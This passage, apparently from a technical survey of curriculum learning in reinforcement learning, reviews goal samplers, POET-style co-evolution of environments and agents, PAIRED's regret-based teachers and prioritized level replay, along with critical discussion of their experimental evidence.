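where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps. If Alice sets a task in 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 60. A 30-step task that Bob fails earns Alice only 20, and a 10-step task that Bob completes in 12 earns 2. Alice therefore does best by finding the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do.

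Sukhbaatar and colleagues also analyse this game's equilibrium when the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, and each policy is a lookup table. If Alice earned a reward on some task, Bob would be taking longer than Alice and could improve by taking the shortest route, so Alice earns nothing at equilibrium. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never sets, Alice could earn a reward by setting it. Bob must therefore take the shortest route between every pair of states.

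That would be far stronger than a high average, but the argument does not apply to ordinary training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that when the policies change only in small steps, Bob is sure to be fast only on the tasks that Alice sets. They can guarantee nothing when the policies are neural networks. In their experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way.

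Self-play still sped up learning on several later tasks, including one in the strategy game StarCraft, if the self-play episodes are not counted as training. But those episodes do add to the training needed, and Florensa and colleagues note that training Alice takes as many attempts as training Bob. The tasks Alice sets also have to resemble the final one. In a maze where the final task always began with the light off, the repeat version did poorly when the light was usually on at the start of self-play, because Bob got little practice at turning it on.

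*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a later form of self-play in which Bob can also learn from Alice's demonstration after he fails, and the designer can penalise Alice for undesirable goals. Self-play suits environments that are easy to reset or reverse and whose goals are hard to list. It helps to plot where Alice stops, since a narrow cluster means that Bob is practising only a narrow skill.

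### AMIGo's rising threshold

Goal GAN does not suit mazes whose walls change every episode. Its generator does not take the maze layout as input, so it may propose a spot that was open in the last episode but is now inside a wall. In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) trained a teacher that observes the whole grid and picks one tile. The student must change what is on that tile, for example by moving there or picking up a key.

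The teacher earns 0.7 if the student takes at least t* steps to achieve the proposed goal, and loses 0.3 if the student is faster or never succeeds. The threshold t* rises by 1 whenever the student succeeds in more than t* steps ten times in a row, so goals that once earned the teacher a reward later earn it a penalty. Both networks also receive the maze's own reward when the student finishes the maze. AMIGo uses the proposed goals as a means of solving that one hard task.

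Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six sets of mazes with keys, locked doors and obstacles, using five runs for each. On the three medium sets, it performed about as well as the best methods that reward exploration directly. On the three hard sets, its average rewards were 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17. No other method exceeded 0.23 on the first hard set or earned any reward on the other two. The undo version of asymmetric self-play earned no reward on any of the six sets.

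These averages hide large differences between runs. On the hardest set, the standard deviation was 0.34, twice the mean. One run earning 0.85 and four earning nothing would give exactly this mean and standard deviation. Anyone using AMIGo on a hard task should plan for several runs.

Counting steps is also a crude way to measure difficulty. The teacher earns a reward for proposing a distant tile even if the student learns nothing useful by reaching it. The original version requires a grid that both networks can observe in full. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) extended the method to goals expressed in language.

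### ALP-GMM and learning progress

Portelas and colleagues proposed to sample tasks by learning progress instead. Their teacher, ALP-GMM, picks the numbers that describe a task, such as the height and spacing of stumps on a track for a simulated two-legged walker. The same track never appears twice, so the teacher compares each return with the one from the most similar earlier task:

ALP = |r_new − r_old|.

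It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the latest 250 tasks and their ALP values, and draws new tasks mostly from the Gaussians with the highest average ALP. It picks 20% of tasks at random to detect progress elsewhere.

Over 32 runs, students trained this way mastered an average of 39.6% of the test tracks, compared with 18.2% for students trained on random tracks. When Portelas and colleagues raised the maximum stump height from 3 to 5, which made more of the tracks impossible, the averages fell to 34.3% and 12.6%. A hand-made curriculum did better for a walker with short legs, because it started on the few tracks that walker could manage. It did worse for the standard walker, which forgot the easy tracks once the curriculum had moved on to the hardest ones. A larger four-legged walker mastered nearly the whole test set after training on random tracks.

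Each comparison uses only two attempts, so chance affects it strongly. On a pass/fail task where p has stopped changing, the measured ALP averages 2p(1 − p), so the random door gets the highest possible value, 0.5. This could be one reason Florensa and colleagues found that choosing goals by learning progress worked about as well as using their success band.

The choice between the two methods depends largely on what the builder knows. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) lists the prior knowledge each method requires. Goal GAN needs a definition of mastery, while ALP-GMM needs neither that nor a set of easy tasks to start from. It does need the tasks to be described by a few numbers, with similar numbers giving similar difficulty. The paper also introduces Parkour, an obstacle course where difficulty changes abruptly between neighbouring settings, and the methods tested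 left it largely unsolved.

### Goal and task samplers in 2025 and 2026

Recent samplers mostly still choose goals of intermediate difficulty but estimate difficulty in other ways. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) is about robots that bend flexible objects such as cables into a requested shape. The teacher takes candidate shapes from past experience and tests the student on them in a learned simulation. It keeps those where the student's closest approach averages slightly outside the tolerance for success. This saves real attempts, although errors in the simulation will distort the estimates. *TEACH* (2025) favours goals where learning progress has varied most over recent steps.

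Some robotics work does not use a learned generator. In *Prepare to Turn* (2026), a four-legged robot runs through a sequence of goals, and a single number between 0 and 1 sets how hard they are. At 0, each goal is roughly straight ahead and the sampled distance is 1.5 to 2 metres. At 1, the robot may have to turn by up to 180 degrees, and the distance ranges from 0 to 4.5 metres. The number rises when the success rate exceeds 80% and falls when it drops below 20%. Adjusting difficulty this way is probably the best place to start when the designer already knows what makes a goal harder.

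*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a curriculum based on straight-line distance can lead a student into a dead end in a maze. In one of the paper's mazes, an earlier method moved the training goals steadily closer to the target until they reached the wall in front of it. The paper's own method compares tasks by the observations and rewards the student collects on them, and it moved the goals through the gap in the wall. The student must succeed once on the target task before the method can plan a route this way. Until then, the method makes random changes to the solved tasks that seem closest to the target.

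Across eight small grid mazes, with five runs each, their method reached a good return on the target sooner than Goal GAN and ALP-GMM did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because they train across all goals rather than for a particular target.

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) relax the assumption that students also master the tasks that lie between their training tasks. They link environments in a graph that runs from easier to harder, and assume that a student trained on one environment masters only some of its neighbours. The teacher first follows random paths through the graph, moving to the next environment once the student solves the current one. Later it concentrates on regions where PVL is high, to find environments the student has not mastered.

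### What 98% coverage leaves open

Coverage is an average, so a coverage of 0.98 does not show how the failures are spread. At most 2% of goals can fail every time, and at most 4% can fail at least half the time. But if 2% do fail every time, the CVaR over the worst 2% of goals is zero. Failures may well cluster like this, because the goals that are hardest to reach come last in the curriculum.

The average also covers only the goals in one environment. The ant observes its position, its joint angles and velocities, and the goal's location, but not the walls, so the policy can only learn the maze's layout through its weights. If someone moved a wall, the ant would receive the same observations and walk into the wall. Florensa and colleagues did not test their finished policies with changed walls, a heavier body or faulty sensors, so high coverage is no evidence that the policies would handle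 these changes.

Castanet and colleagues use a teacher that predicts the student's success on each goal and spreads its proposals over goals where the outcome is uncertain. They prove, under assumptions about the accuracy of these predictions, that if the environment changes after the student has mastered every goal, the teacher will return to the affected goals. This lets the student recover while training continues, but a finished policy has no teacher to direct it back to those goals.

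*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) instead trains across many grid worlds without telling the student the goal. The student has several episodes in the same world to work out the goal, and only its success in the last few counts towards the goal's difficulty, so a goal that it misses at first and then reaches every time is rated easy. A second policy searches for goals that remain hard after this practice, and a third network predicts their difficulty to avoid running every candidate. In tests, students explored and adapted better than those trained with alternative curricula, including with new objectives, rules and room layouts. These results are evidence from held-out levels, which coverage of a single maze cannot provide, but all the levels came from the same family of grid worlds.

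## Evolving environments and agents together

Evolutionary methods can change the terrain, for example by widening a gap or roughening the ground, which a teacher that only moves the goal cannot do. They make random changes to existing levels and keep the results that suit the agents' current abilities. The best-known is POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET trains a separate agent for each level rather than a single student, so a run ends with collections of levels and policies.

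### Minimal criterion coevolution

POET grew out of minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley published in 2017. Their system evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Although the system does not rank mazes by difficulty or networks by skill, the mazes became more complex in a single run and the networks continued to solve them.

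Wang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this scheme. Once a network solves a maze, it has no incentive to solve it better. The system also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little practice, so complexity can grow only by drift. POET therefore trains each agent on its own level and admits levels that the agents can only partly solve. This loses a useful property of the older method, which kept only mazes with a known solution.

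### How POET works

The experiments use a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross an obstacle course from left to right within 2,000 steps. It has four motors, ten range readings of the ground ahead and 14 readings of its own body. A fall costs 100 points and ends the episode. Otherwise the reward at each step is

130 × (distance moved) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque).

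An agent solves a course if it reaches the end with a total reward of at least 230. A few numbers set each course's ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of its stairs, and the roughness of its ground. A stored random seed determines the remaining details, so each course is a single fixed level.

The run starts with flat ground and a network with random weights. To train an agent, POET uses an evolution strategy. It makes n = 512 copies of the agent's weights, adds random noise σεᵢ to each copy, and runs them all on the agent's level. If copy i scores Eᵢ, the weights move in the direction

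(1/nσ) Σᵢ Eᵢεᵢ,

so the noise that led to high scores has the most influence. Other reinforcement learning algorithms could do the same job.

POET also creates new levels at intervals. Any level whose agent scores at least 200 can be a parent. POET makes 512 children by copying randomly chosen parents, changing some of their settings by a small step (0.2 for stump height, 0.4 for gap width) and drawing a new seed. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent. If that agent scores below 50 or above 300, POET discards the child as too hard or too easy.

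It ranks the remaining children by novelty, the average distance between a child's numbers and those of the five most similar levels, past or present. For each child in that order, it tries every agent, gives the child a copy of the best one, and checks the limits of 50 and 300 again. It admits only a few children each time, and removes the oldest pairs when the population exceeds 20.

The last part of the procedure is transfer, in which POET periodically tests every agent on every other agent's level, both before and after one training step there. If the best of these candidates beats the level's current agent, a copy of the candidate replaces that agent.

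The limits of 50 and 300 take little computation to apply because they need only a score, not an estimated success rate, but a score between them doesn't prove that a level can be solved. A walker that crosses half a course and stops safely before an impassable gap scores well over 50, so POET could admit that course and train an agent on it until the course became the oldest in the population.

### The walker that learned to stand

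Wang and colleagues describe one case in which transfer clearly mattered. On flat ground, an agent had learned to shuffle forwards on bent knees without fully standing up. At iteration 400, the flat level produced a child level with small stumps, and a copy of the agent began training there. The copy often stumbled, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

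At iteration 1,175, a transfer test showed that this agent also outperformed the kneeling walker on the original flat level, and a copy of it replaced that walker there. The copy then adapted its upright gait to ground without obstacles.

To see what would have happened without transfer, Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling walker on flat ground alone for 3,000 iterations. Its gait hardly changed, and it scored 309. The upright walker scored 349 after the same amount of training.

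Both scores are far above the success mark of 230, so the flat level counted as solved all along, but the kneeling walker's regret was at least 40 points. A teacher that measured only success would have had no basis for returning to this level, and further practice on it did not help. The agent needed experience with stumps, which nobody would have suggested for learning to walk on flat ground.

### Three comparisons

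Wang and colleagues first tested whether an agent could learn POET's hardest levels directly. They took three levels that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents on each from scratch with the same evolution strategy. They made five attempts per level, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These agents walked up to a difficult obstacle and stood still, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

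The second comparison gave the new agents a curriculum. Wang and colleagues called a level challenging if it met one of three conditions: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide, or roughness of at least 4.5. Levels that met two conditions were very challenging, and those that met all three were extremely challenging. They sampled 18 levels that POET had solved, six from each of three runs, as targets. For each target, an agent started on flat ground and moved to a new level whenever it scored 200. Each obstacle setting then had an equal chance of staying the same or rising one step towards the target.

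This direct-path curriculum often solved the challenging targets but failed on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones. As difficulty rose, the closest level it could solve was further from the target.

For the third comparison, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer switched off. Those runs solved no extremely challenging levels, whereas every ordinary POET run solved some. This comparison is better evidence for the design than the other two because it changes only one component and does not start from a list of POET's successes.

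Transfers were also frequent. Each ordinary run included about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident agent with the best available candidate, and between 49% and 54% succeeded. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or some 61,000 core-hours.

### Choosing the test after the result

In the first two comparisons, the rival methods were tested only on levels that POET had already solved, and POET was never tested on levels chosen by someone else. Wang and colleagues accept that a search with no fixed target makes some after-the-fact analysis unavoidable, and that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. The comparisons show that a branching search solved levels that a single path did not, but they do not show how many hard levels POET would solve if an outsider picked them.

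The allocation of training steps also favoured POET. Each direct-path agent received as many steps as POET had used along the line of ancestors leading to the target. But POET trains up to 20 agents at once, and there is no way to tell beforehand which line will succeed, so someone who wanted a walker for one particular course would have to train all of them.

POET trains and scores each agent on one fixed course. During transfer, it tests agents on other courses, but only to find the best agent for each one, so it never rewards an agent for being good on two courses at once.

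### Enhanced POET and its count of solved levels

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed how POET measures novelty. The original measure used stump heights, gap widths and similar parameters, which tied it to obstacles that someone had listed in advance. The new measure uses how the agents rank on a level instead of the level's terrain. POET runs every current and past agent on the level, clips very high and very low scores, and replaces the scores with ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two levels is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

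With five agents, for example, the ranks are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If a second level reverses the order, the distance is the maximum, √(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.58. If a third level halves every score but preserves the order, its distance from the first is 0 (provided clipping doesn't change the ranks), even though it is much harder. The measure therefore favours new kinds of difficulty over greater difficulty of the same kind. A walker that holds one leg in the air might rank last on flat ground and first among high stumps, so stumps would count as new.

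With the original obstacles, the new measure needed 82% more training to produce the same range of difficulty, but it also works with terrain that isn't defined by a list of features. Enhanced POET generates its terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can become steadily more complex.

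Wang and colleagues also made the transfer test stricter. A newcomer now has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step on the new level. The share of successful replacements fell from 50% to 22%, yet POET solved equally hard levels with 80% as much computation. They conclude that many of the original replacements were false positives, which is plausible because with 20 pairs each resident was compared with 38 candidates, and the best of 38 noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck. The 2019 figure of about one half therefore overstates how often transfer helped.

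To measure progress, they proposed the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A new level adds 1 to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard when POET tests it against every agent the run has produced so far, including those no longer active.
- Some agent in the run eventually solves it.

Over five runs of each version, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, as its simple obstacles ran out of variety. Enhanced POET's count rose more slowly after 30,000 iterations but was still rising at 60,000. Each Enhanced POET run took about 12 days on 750 cores.

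ANNECS is a reasonable measure of whether a run is still producing levels that its earlier agents could not have handled easily. It doesn't measure any one agent's ability well, because it adds up levels solved by different agents. If each of 100 agents solves its own level and no other, the count can reach 100 even though each agent solves only 1% of those levels.

The 2020 paper again compared POET with simpler training, using 15 levels from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. One curriculum began with flat ground and raised the whole landscape towards the target in steps of 2% of its full height. Neither this curriculum nor direct training solved any of the late levels, whether the agent learned by the evolution strategy or by PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. This time the budget included the computation used for transfers into the target's ancestors. But all 15 levels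 were still chosen from those POET had solved.

### How the agents do on other levels

Wang and colleagues also took the agents from the first 80 solved levels of one run and tested each agent on all 80 levels. Agents mostly did badly on levels created long after their own, which tend to be harder, but they also had only limited success on earlier levels. No agent could solve most of the 80, and Wang and colleagues describe the agents as specialists.

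*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (Dharna, Togelius and Soros, 2020) adapted POET to two simple video games, with a similar result. In one, the player has to carry a key to a door while avoiding or killing monsters. In the other, which resembles the arcade game Solar Fox, the player collects coins while being shot at. The program, PINSKY, admits a level only if a planning algorithm can win it and a random player cannot. Every level it keeps therefore has a known solution, which makes the share that the agents solve more informative than POET's list of successes.

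PINSKY's agents solved 380 of 448 levels in the coin game, 443 of 684 in the key game, and only 173 of 1,353 when a level could have several doors. The reward was partly to blame, because killing monsters could earn more than finishing. One agent picked up the key, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword forever. With a reward for reaching the goal quickly, the share of solved levels rose to 83% and 90% in two runs with one door, and from about 13% to 29% with several. Still, no agent could solve every level. Training from scratch failed on late levels of the key game but succeeded on those of the coin game, so the case for an elaborate search was stronger in the key game.

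Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) tested robustness more directly in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*. They let the walker's leg sizes evolve along with its network, and compared POET with a hand-made curriculum that rotated through five courses: flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs. The walkers spent five generations on each course at a time, and an obstacle course became harder once a walker scored 150 on it. They ran each method ten times, with the same number of evaluations for both.

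The researchers then generated 50 new courses in five categories of difficulty. POET's walkers scored higher on flat ground, but the walkers from the rotating curriculum did best in the hardest category. The pattern was the same on altered versions of the courses each method had trained on. POET led on its original courses and on slightly changed ones, but fell behind after eight changes.

This is evidence against assuming that POET's variety makes any one agent robust. A walker in the rotating curriculum had to cope with all five courses to survive, whereas a POET walker had to do well on only one. The evidence should be treated with caution because the rotating curriculum's scores were fairly low everywhere, and POET had not had enough computing time to reach very difficult terrain.

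Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) report more favourable results in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*. They suspected that a network of fixed size eventually lacks the capacity for harder terrain, so they let the agents' networks grow during an Enhanced POET run. ANNECS rose steadily with the best growing version, whereas its growth began to slow after about 13,000 iterations with fixed networks.

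They also tested the agents on levels that other methods had produced, so that no method was judged only on its own levels. Agents from each of four methods tried the latest 20 levels from the other three. The best method's agents, counted as a group rather than as a single policy, left 10% of these 60 levels unsolved. Nasir and colleagues also found that agents from late in a run could handle many of its other levels, which is hard to reconcile with the specialist agents of 2020. Each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours, so they used only two random seeds per method, and it is difficult to say which result is typical.

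### Evolved tasks in 2025 and 2026

POET remains a common starting point. The survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) treats it as the foundation of work that evolves a robot's body, controller and environment together. Another survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), lists successors to POET in which language models write the levels as code.

One recent change is to train a single student on the evolved tasks. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* for language models that work through a command line. An automated system makes an existing task harder by adding steps, changing the situation to a less familiar one, or requiring a rarer skill. It keeps the new version only if a reference solution passes the task's automatic check and doing nothing fails it. Every task it keeps therefore has a known solution, as in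 PINSKY.

The system creates these tasks without looking at the student's failures. It adapts to the student during training, when the student starts with the earliest version of a task and moves on once it succeeds in more than six of eight attempts. Fan and colleagues argue that a method that targets the student's current mistakes runs out of material as those mistakes become rare. After 200 training steps, two models had gained 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a held-out set of command-line tasks, and did better than models trained on tasks aimed at their own failures.

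This is better evidence of generalisation than a list of solved training levels, because it tests a single policy on tasks that the method did not create, but it is still only an average.

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) keep the specialists and look for a use for them. They leave the environment unchanged and evolve the reward function, an extension Wang and colleagues suggested in 2019. The system tests every policy under every reward in the population. A reward and its policy survive only if that policy scores highest on that reward and beats random behaviour, so the system selects for specialists.

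In a simple card environment, Bolouri and colleagues froze 15 surviving policies from each run and trained a further policy to switch between them on ten new objectives. After 10,000 episodes, this combination beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes more often than not. So a collection of specialists can speed up later learning, although the comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the collection. The switching policy also had to train on each new objective, so the result does not show that the collection can handle an unfamiliar task without more training.

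### What a finished population establishes

Each success in a completed POET run shows only that one network reached the end of one course, with specific obstacle settings and a specific seed, and scored at least 230. A run that ends with 300 solved levels can be mistaken for statistical evidence. If those were 300 successes by one policy on independently drawn courses, the bound given earlier for average scores would put that policy's true success rate at 91% or more, with 99% confidence.

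That calculation does not apply here. The levels are on the list because an agent solved them, and the 300 successes may belong to 300 different policies, each of which might solve only its own level. For a course outside the list, the run gives no lower bound on the success rate and no rule for choosing which agent to send. Trying them all and keeping the best is possible in simulation, but not where a fall would break the robot.

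Evolution can also be used to test a finished agent. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) kept a robot's controller fixed and evolved the terrain. Their program describes each terrain with 64 numbers and searches for terrains that cause many different kinds of trouble, such as stumbling, hard footfalls or drifting off course. It runs the robot 20 times on each terrain and favours those where the robot goes wrong consistently, so that a terrain is not selected because of one unlucky step.

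In about eight hours on two graphics cards, the search collected 930 terrains for Cassie, a two-legged robot, including 598 on which its body hit the ground at least once. One terrain showed that the controller consistently turned the robot to one side on a platform of a particular width, a fault that tests on ordinary stairs and slopes could easily have missed. A developer could run the same search against any agent from a POET population. It could reveal some of that agent's weaknesses, but finding none would not prove that the agent had none.

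## Training a teacher and reusing its best levels

POET's score limits, 50 and 300, were set by hand for one walker and one reward. A more general approach is to reward the teacher for the levels it produces, so that it learns which levels earn a high reward. The student adapts to the levels the teacher proposes, so the teacher's reward largely determines what kind of policy training produces.

### What the teacher should aim for

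Suppose the level space has only three levels and the student can choose between four policies, with these returns:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.67 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 10 |

Level 3 is almost impossible, since no policy gets a return above 1 there. Policy A has the best average. Policy C has the best worst case, because it alone gets any return on level 3, although it does badly on the other two. Policy B has the smallest maximum regret, which is 3. The best achievable returns on the three levels are 10, 10 and 1, and B falls short of them by 3, 3 and 1. A falls 5 short on level 2, C falls 9 short on levels 1 and 2, and D falls 10 short on level 1.

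Each of these choices corresponds to a kind of teacher. A teacher that picks levels uniformly at random steers the student towards A. A teacher rewarded for lowering the student's return proposes level 3 to any student using A, B or D, and the student's best reply is C. A teacher whose reward is the student's regret gets at most 1 from level 3, so it concentrates on the other two levels. If it proposes level 1 with probability 0.35 and level 2 otherwise, B has the best average return, at 7, compared with 6.75 for A and 6.5 for D. B's regret is 3 on both levels, so the teacher gains nothing by changing the mixture.

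Dennis and colleagues trace these three rules to the theory of decisions under ignorance, which covers choices whose probabilities are unknown. They also proved a more general result about rankings that never prefer a policy whose best result is below another's worst. If there are finitely many levels and policies, and one further mild condition holds, any such ranking is equivalent to ranking policies by their average return over levels that some teacher picks in response to each policy. Choosing a teacher is therefore much the same as choosing a decision rule. Minimax regret seems sensible when nobody knows which levels the agent will meet, but if level 1 were far more common than the others, A would be the better policy.

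The worst-case rule fails when some levels are impossible. If no policy could get a return above 0 on level 3, all four policies would have a worst return of 0 and the rule could not separate them. Maze generators produce such levels easily. A teacher rewarded for low returns can wall off the goal, and the student will get 0 whatever it learns. A hard but solvable maze earns the teacher the same reward only until the student solves it, so the teacher tends towards making unsolvable mazes, from which the student learns nothing.

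Dennis and colleagues saw the same collapse with a hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, where the teacher pushes on the joints instead of placing walls. They capped the teacher's pushes at a tenth of the robot's strength and raised the cap to full strength over 300 iterations. After that, the teacher that minimised return made the task impossible, and the hopper's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. A teacher rewarded for regret kept the task feasible, and its hopper performed better under changes in mass and friction.

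### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues devised PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) to reward a teacher for regret without knowing the best achievable return. It trains three networks: the teacher, a student called the protagonist, and a second agent called the antagonist, whose return stands in for the best achievable one.

1. The teacher builds a maze one object at a time. It places the agent, then the goal, then one block at each step. It sees the whole grid so far, plus some random numbers that let it build a different maze each time.
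2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Neither agent can affect the other's return, so in effect each simply tries to raise its own.
5. The program updates all three networks by reinforcement learning, and the next round begins.

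The teacher gets no reward for a sealed maze, where both agents get 0, or for a maze that both agents solve equally fast. The maze reward used earlier falls as the agent takes longer. If the antagonist solves a maze in a quarter of the step limit and the protagonist never solves it, the teacher gets 0.775. If the protagonist also fails a longer maze that takes the antagonist three quarters of the limit, the teacher gets only 0.325. The teacher therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, and has to move on once the protagonist has learned it.

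Dennis and colleagues found that comparing the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's average return made the teacher's reward less noisy. But this comparison also rewards the teacher for luck. Suppose both agents always take the best route to a door that opens half the time, and each makes four attempts for a reward of 1 or 0. On average, the antagonist's best return is about 0.94 and the protagonist's mean return is 0.5, so the teacher earns about 0.44 from a maze on which neither agent can improve.

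During training, only PAIRED's agents kept learning to solve longer mazes. For the main test, Dennis and colleagues put the trained agents in mazes that none of the teachers had built, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On easy layouts, such as four connected rooms, the methods did about equally well. On Labyrinth and Maze, the two hardest, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained by a worst-case teacher succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained by domain randomisation never succeeded on either.

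These results show that a regret-based teacher can produce skills that random blocks did not in that experiment. But the agent still failed more than half the time on Labyrinth and four times in five on Maze, far from the ideal policy described by the equilibrium theorem.

In the experiments, a baseline meant to resemble POET did no better than domain randomisation at producing agents that solve long mazes. The baseline kept a population of teachers and a population of agents, and paired them at random for each episode. But every teacher was rewarded for minimising the agent's return, whereas POET's limits of 50 and 300 exclude levels on which agents score very badly. Dennis and colleagues criticise those limits as hand-chosen and wasteful, and their baseline omits them. Its poor result is therefore evidence against populations of worst-case teachers, but only weak evidence about POET.

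### How a trained teacher goes wrong

The teacher's learning problem is harder than the student's. In the maze, it has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and it can't tell from that reward which block made the difference. The two agents also keep changing, so a design that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn none later. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, studied the effects in practice and identified two failures.

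In one, the teacher stops exploring and settles on a narrow set of designs before training ends. Its mazes became emptier as training went on, and an agent trained on sparse mazes does badly on dense ones.

The other failure appeared in CarRacing, a driving game in which the teacher places 12 control points to define a track and the agents drive from camera-like images. Early on, the teacher found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. This gap persisted even on very simple tracks, so the teacher had no incentive to build harder ones, and after about two million steps the tracks became much simpler. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks, although the antagonist had learned to drive them with the same algorithm and data.

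Rewarding the easiest level that the protagonist fails works only if the protagonist then learns that level. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe a feedback loop in all adaptive curricula, in which the curriculum determines the student's experience and the student's behaviour determines the next curriculum. In CarRacing, this loop left both sides stuck in a useless state. A builder can detect this by plotting the two agents' returns on the same levels alongside a measure of level complexity. If the gap between the returns stays open while complexity falls, the protagonist has fallen behind.

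Mediratta and colleagues tried three repairs:

- An entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping action choices varied, for the teacher and both agents. The standard settings for PAIRED had set it to zero.
- Copying, in which the protagonist also learns to match the antagonist's action probabilities. In a two-way version, the antagonist copies the protagonist as well.
- Replacing the neural teacher with random edits to existing levels, while still scoring levels by the gap between the two agents.

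In mazes with exactly 25 blocks, five runs of each version were tested on 12 unfamiliar mazes. The original PAIRED solved 24% of attempts on average. Adding the entropy bonus raised this to 45%. One-way copying alone lowered it to 18%, but the two changes together raised it to 59%. The robust version of PLR, which has no trained teacher, solved 64%.

The best combination varied with the environment. In CarRacing, two-way copying with the entropy bonus worked best, and this version of PAIRED clearly beat robust PLR on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus alone worked best, and copying made results worse. Random edits helped on the two-legged walker's obstacle courses but were less useful than the entropy bonus in mazes. The entropy bonus is therefore the obvious thing to try first, while the others need testing case by case. DEGen, described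 earlier, addresses the delayed reward more directly.

### Prioritized level replay

The alternative is to do without a trained teacher. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, assumed only that a simulator can return to a level it has produced before, for example from a stored random seed. Their procedure, PLR, has few steps:

1. Before each episode, choose at random between a new level and a replay. With a fixed list of levels, replays become more likely as the student works through the list.
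2. For a new level, take one that the student has not seen. For a replay, draw a level that it has seen, using the probabilities below.
3. Run an episode, train on it, and use it to give the level a fresh score.

The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) P_score(i) + ρ P_stale(i),

where P_score(i) is proportional to rank(i)^(−1/β), with rank 1 for the highest score, and P_stale(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the student last played the level. The score resembles positive value loss, except that negative totals count as positive instead of as zero. It measures how wrong the value function was, in either direction. On a level far beyond the student, the value function soon predicts failure correctly and the score is low. On a level that the student solves some of the time, predictions keep missing and the score is high.

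The second term matters because scores go out of date as the student changes. Jiang and colleagues used ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.1 on their main benchmark. This β makes the second-ranked level 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely than the first, so score-based replays go almost entirely to one level until its score drops. With ρ = 0.1, one replay in ten goes to levels the student has not played recently, which refreshes their scores. PLR beat uniform sampling only when it used both terms.

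The benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with random levels. Students trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on 100 others. PLR raised the average test return by 28% relative to uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Combining PLR with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the student sees, raised the return by 76%, though UCB-DrAC alone raised it by 30%.

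The gains were also uneven across games. PLR nearly tripled the return in BigFish, which accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points of average gain, but it made no difference in the Procgen maze game. For the combined method, BigFish and Dodgeball together account for about 50 of the 76 points. A teacher that scored levels by the slope of recent returns, a form of learning progress, improved the average by only 3%.

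PLR also did well in grid worlds with several rooms and locked or obstructed doors. The levels it replayed grew steadily harder, although it was given no information about their difficulty. In the harder family of mazes, a student using PLR with only 6,000 levels beat one that sampled uniformly from about four billion, although PLR seemed to find no useful curriculum there for the first 4,000 updates.

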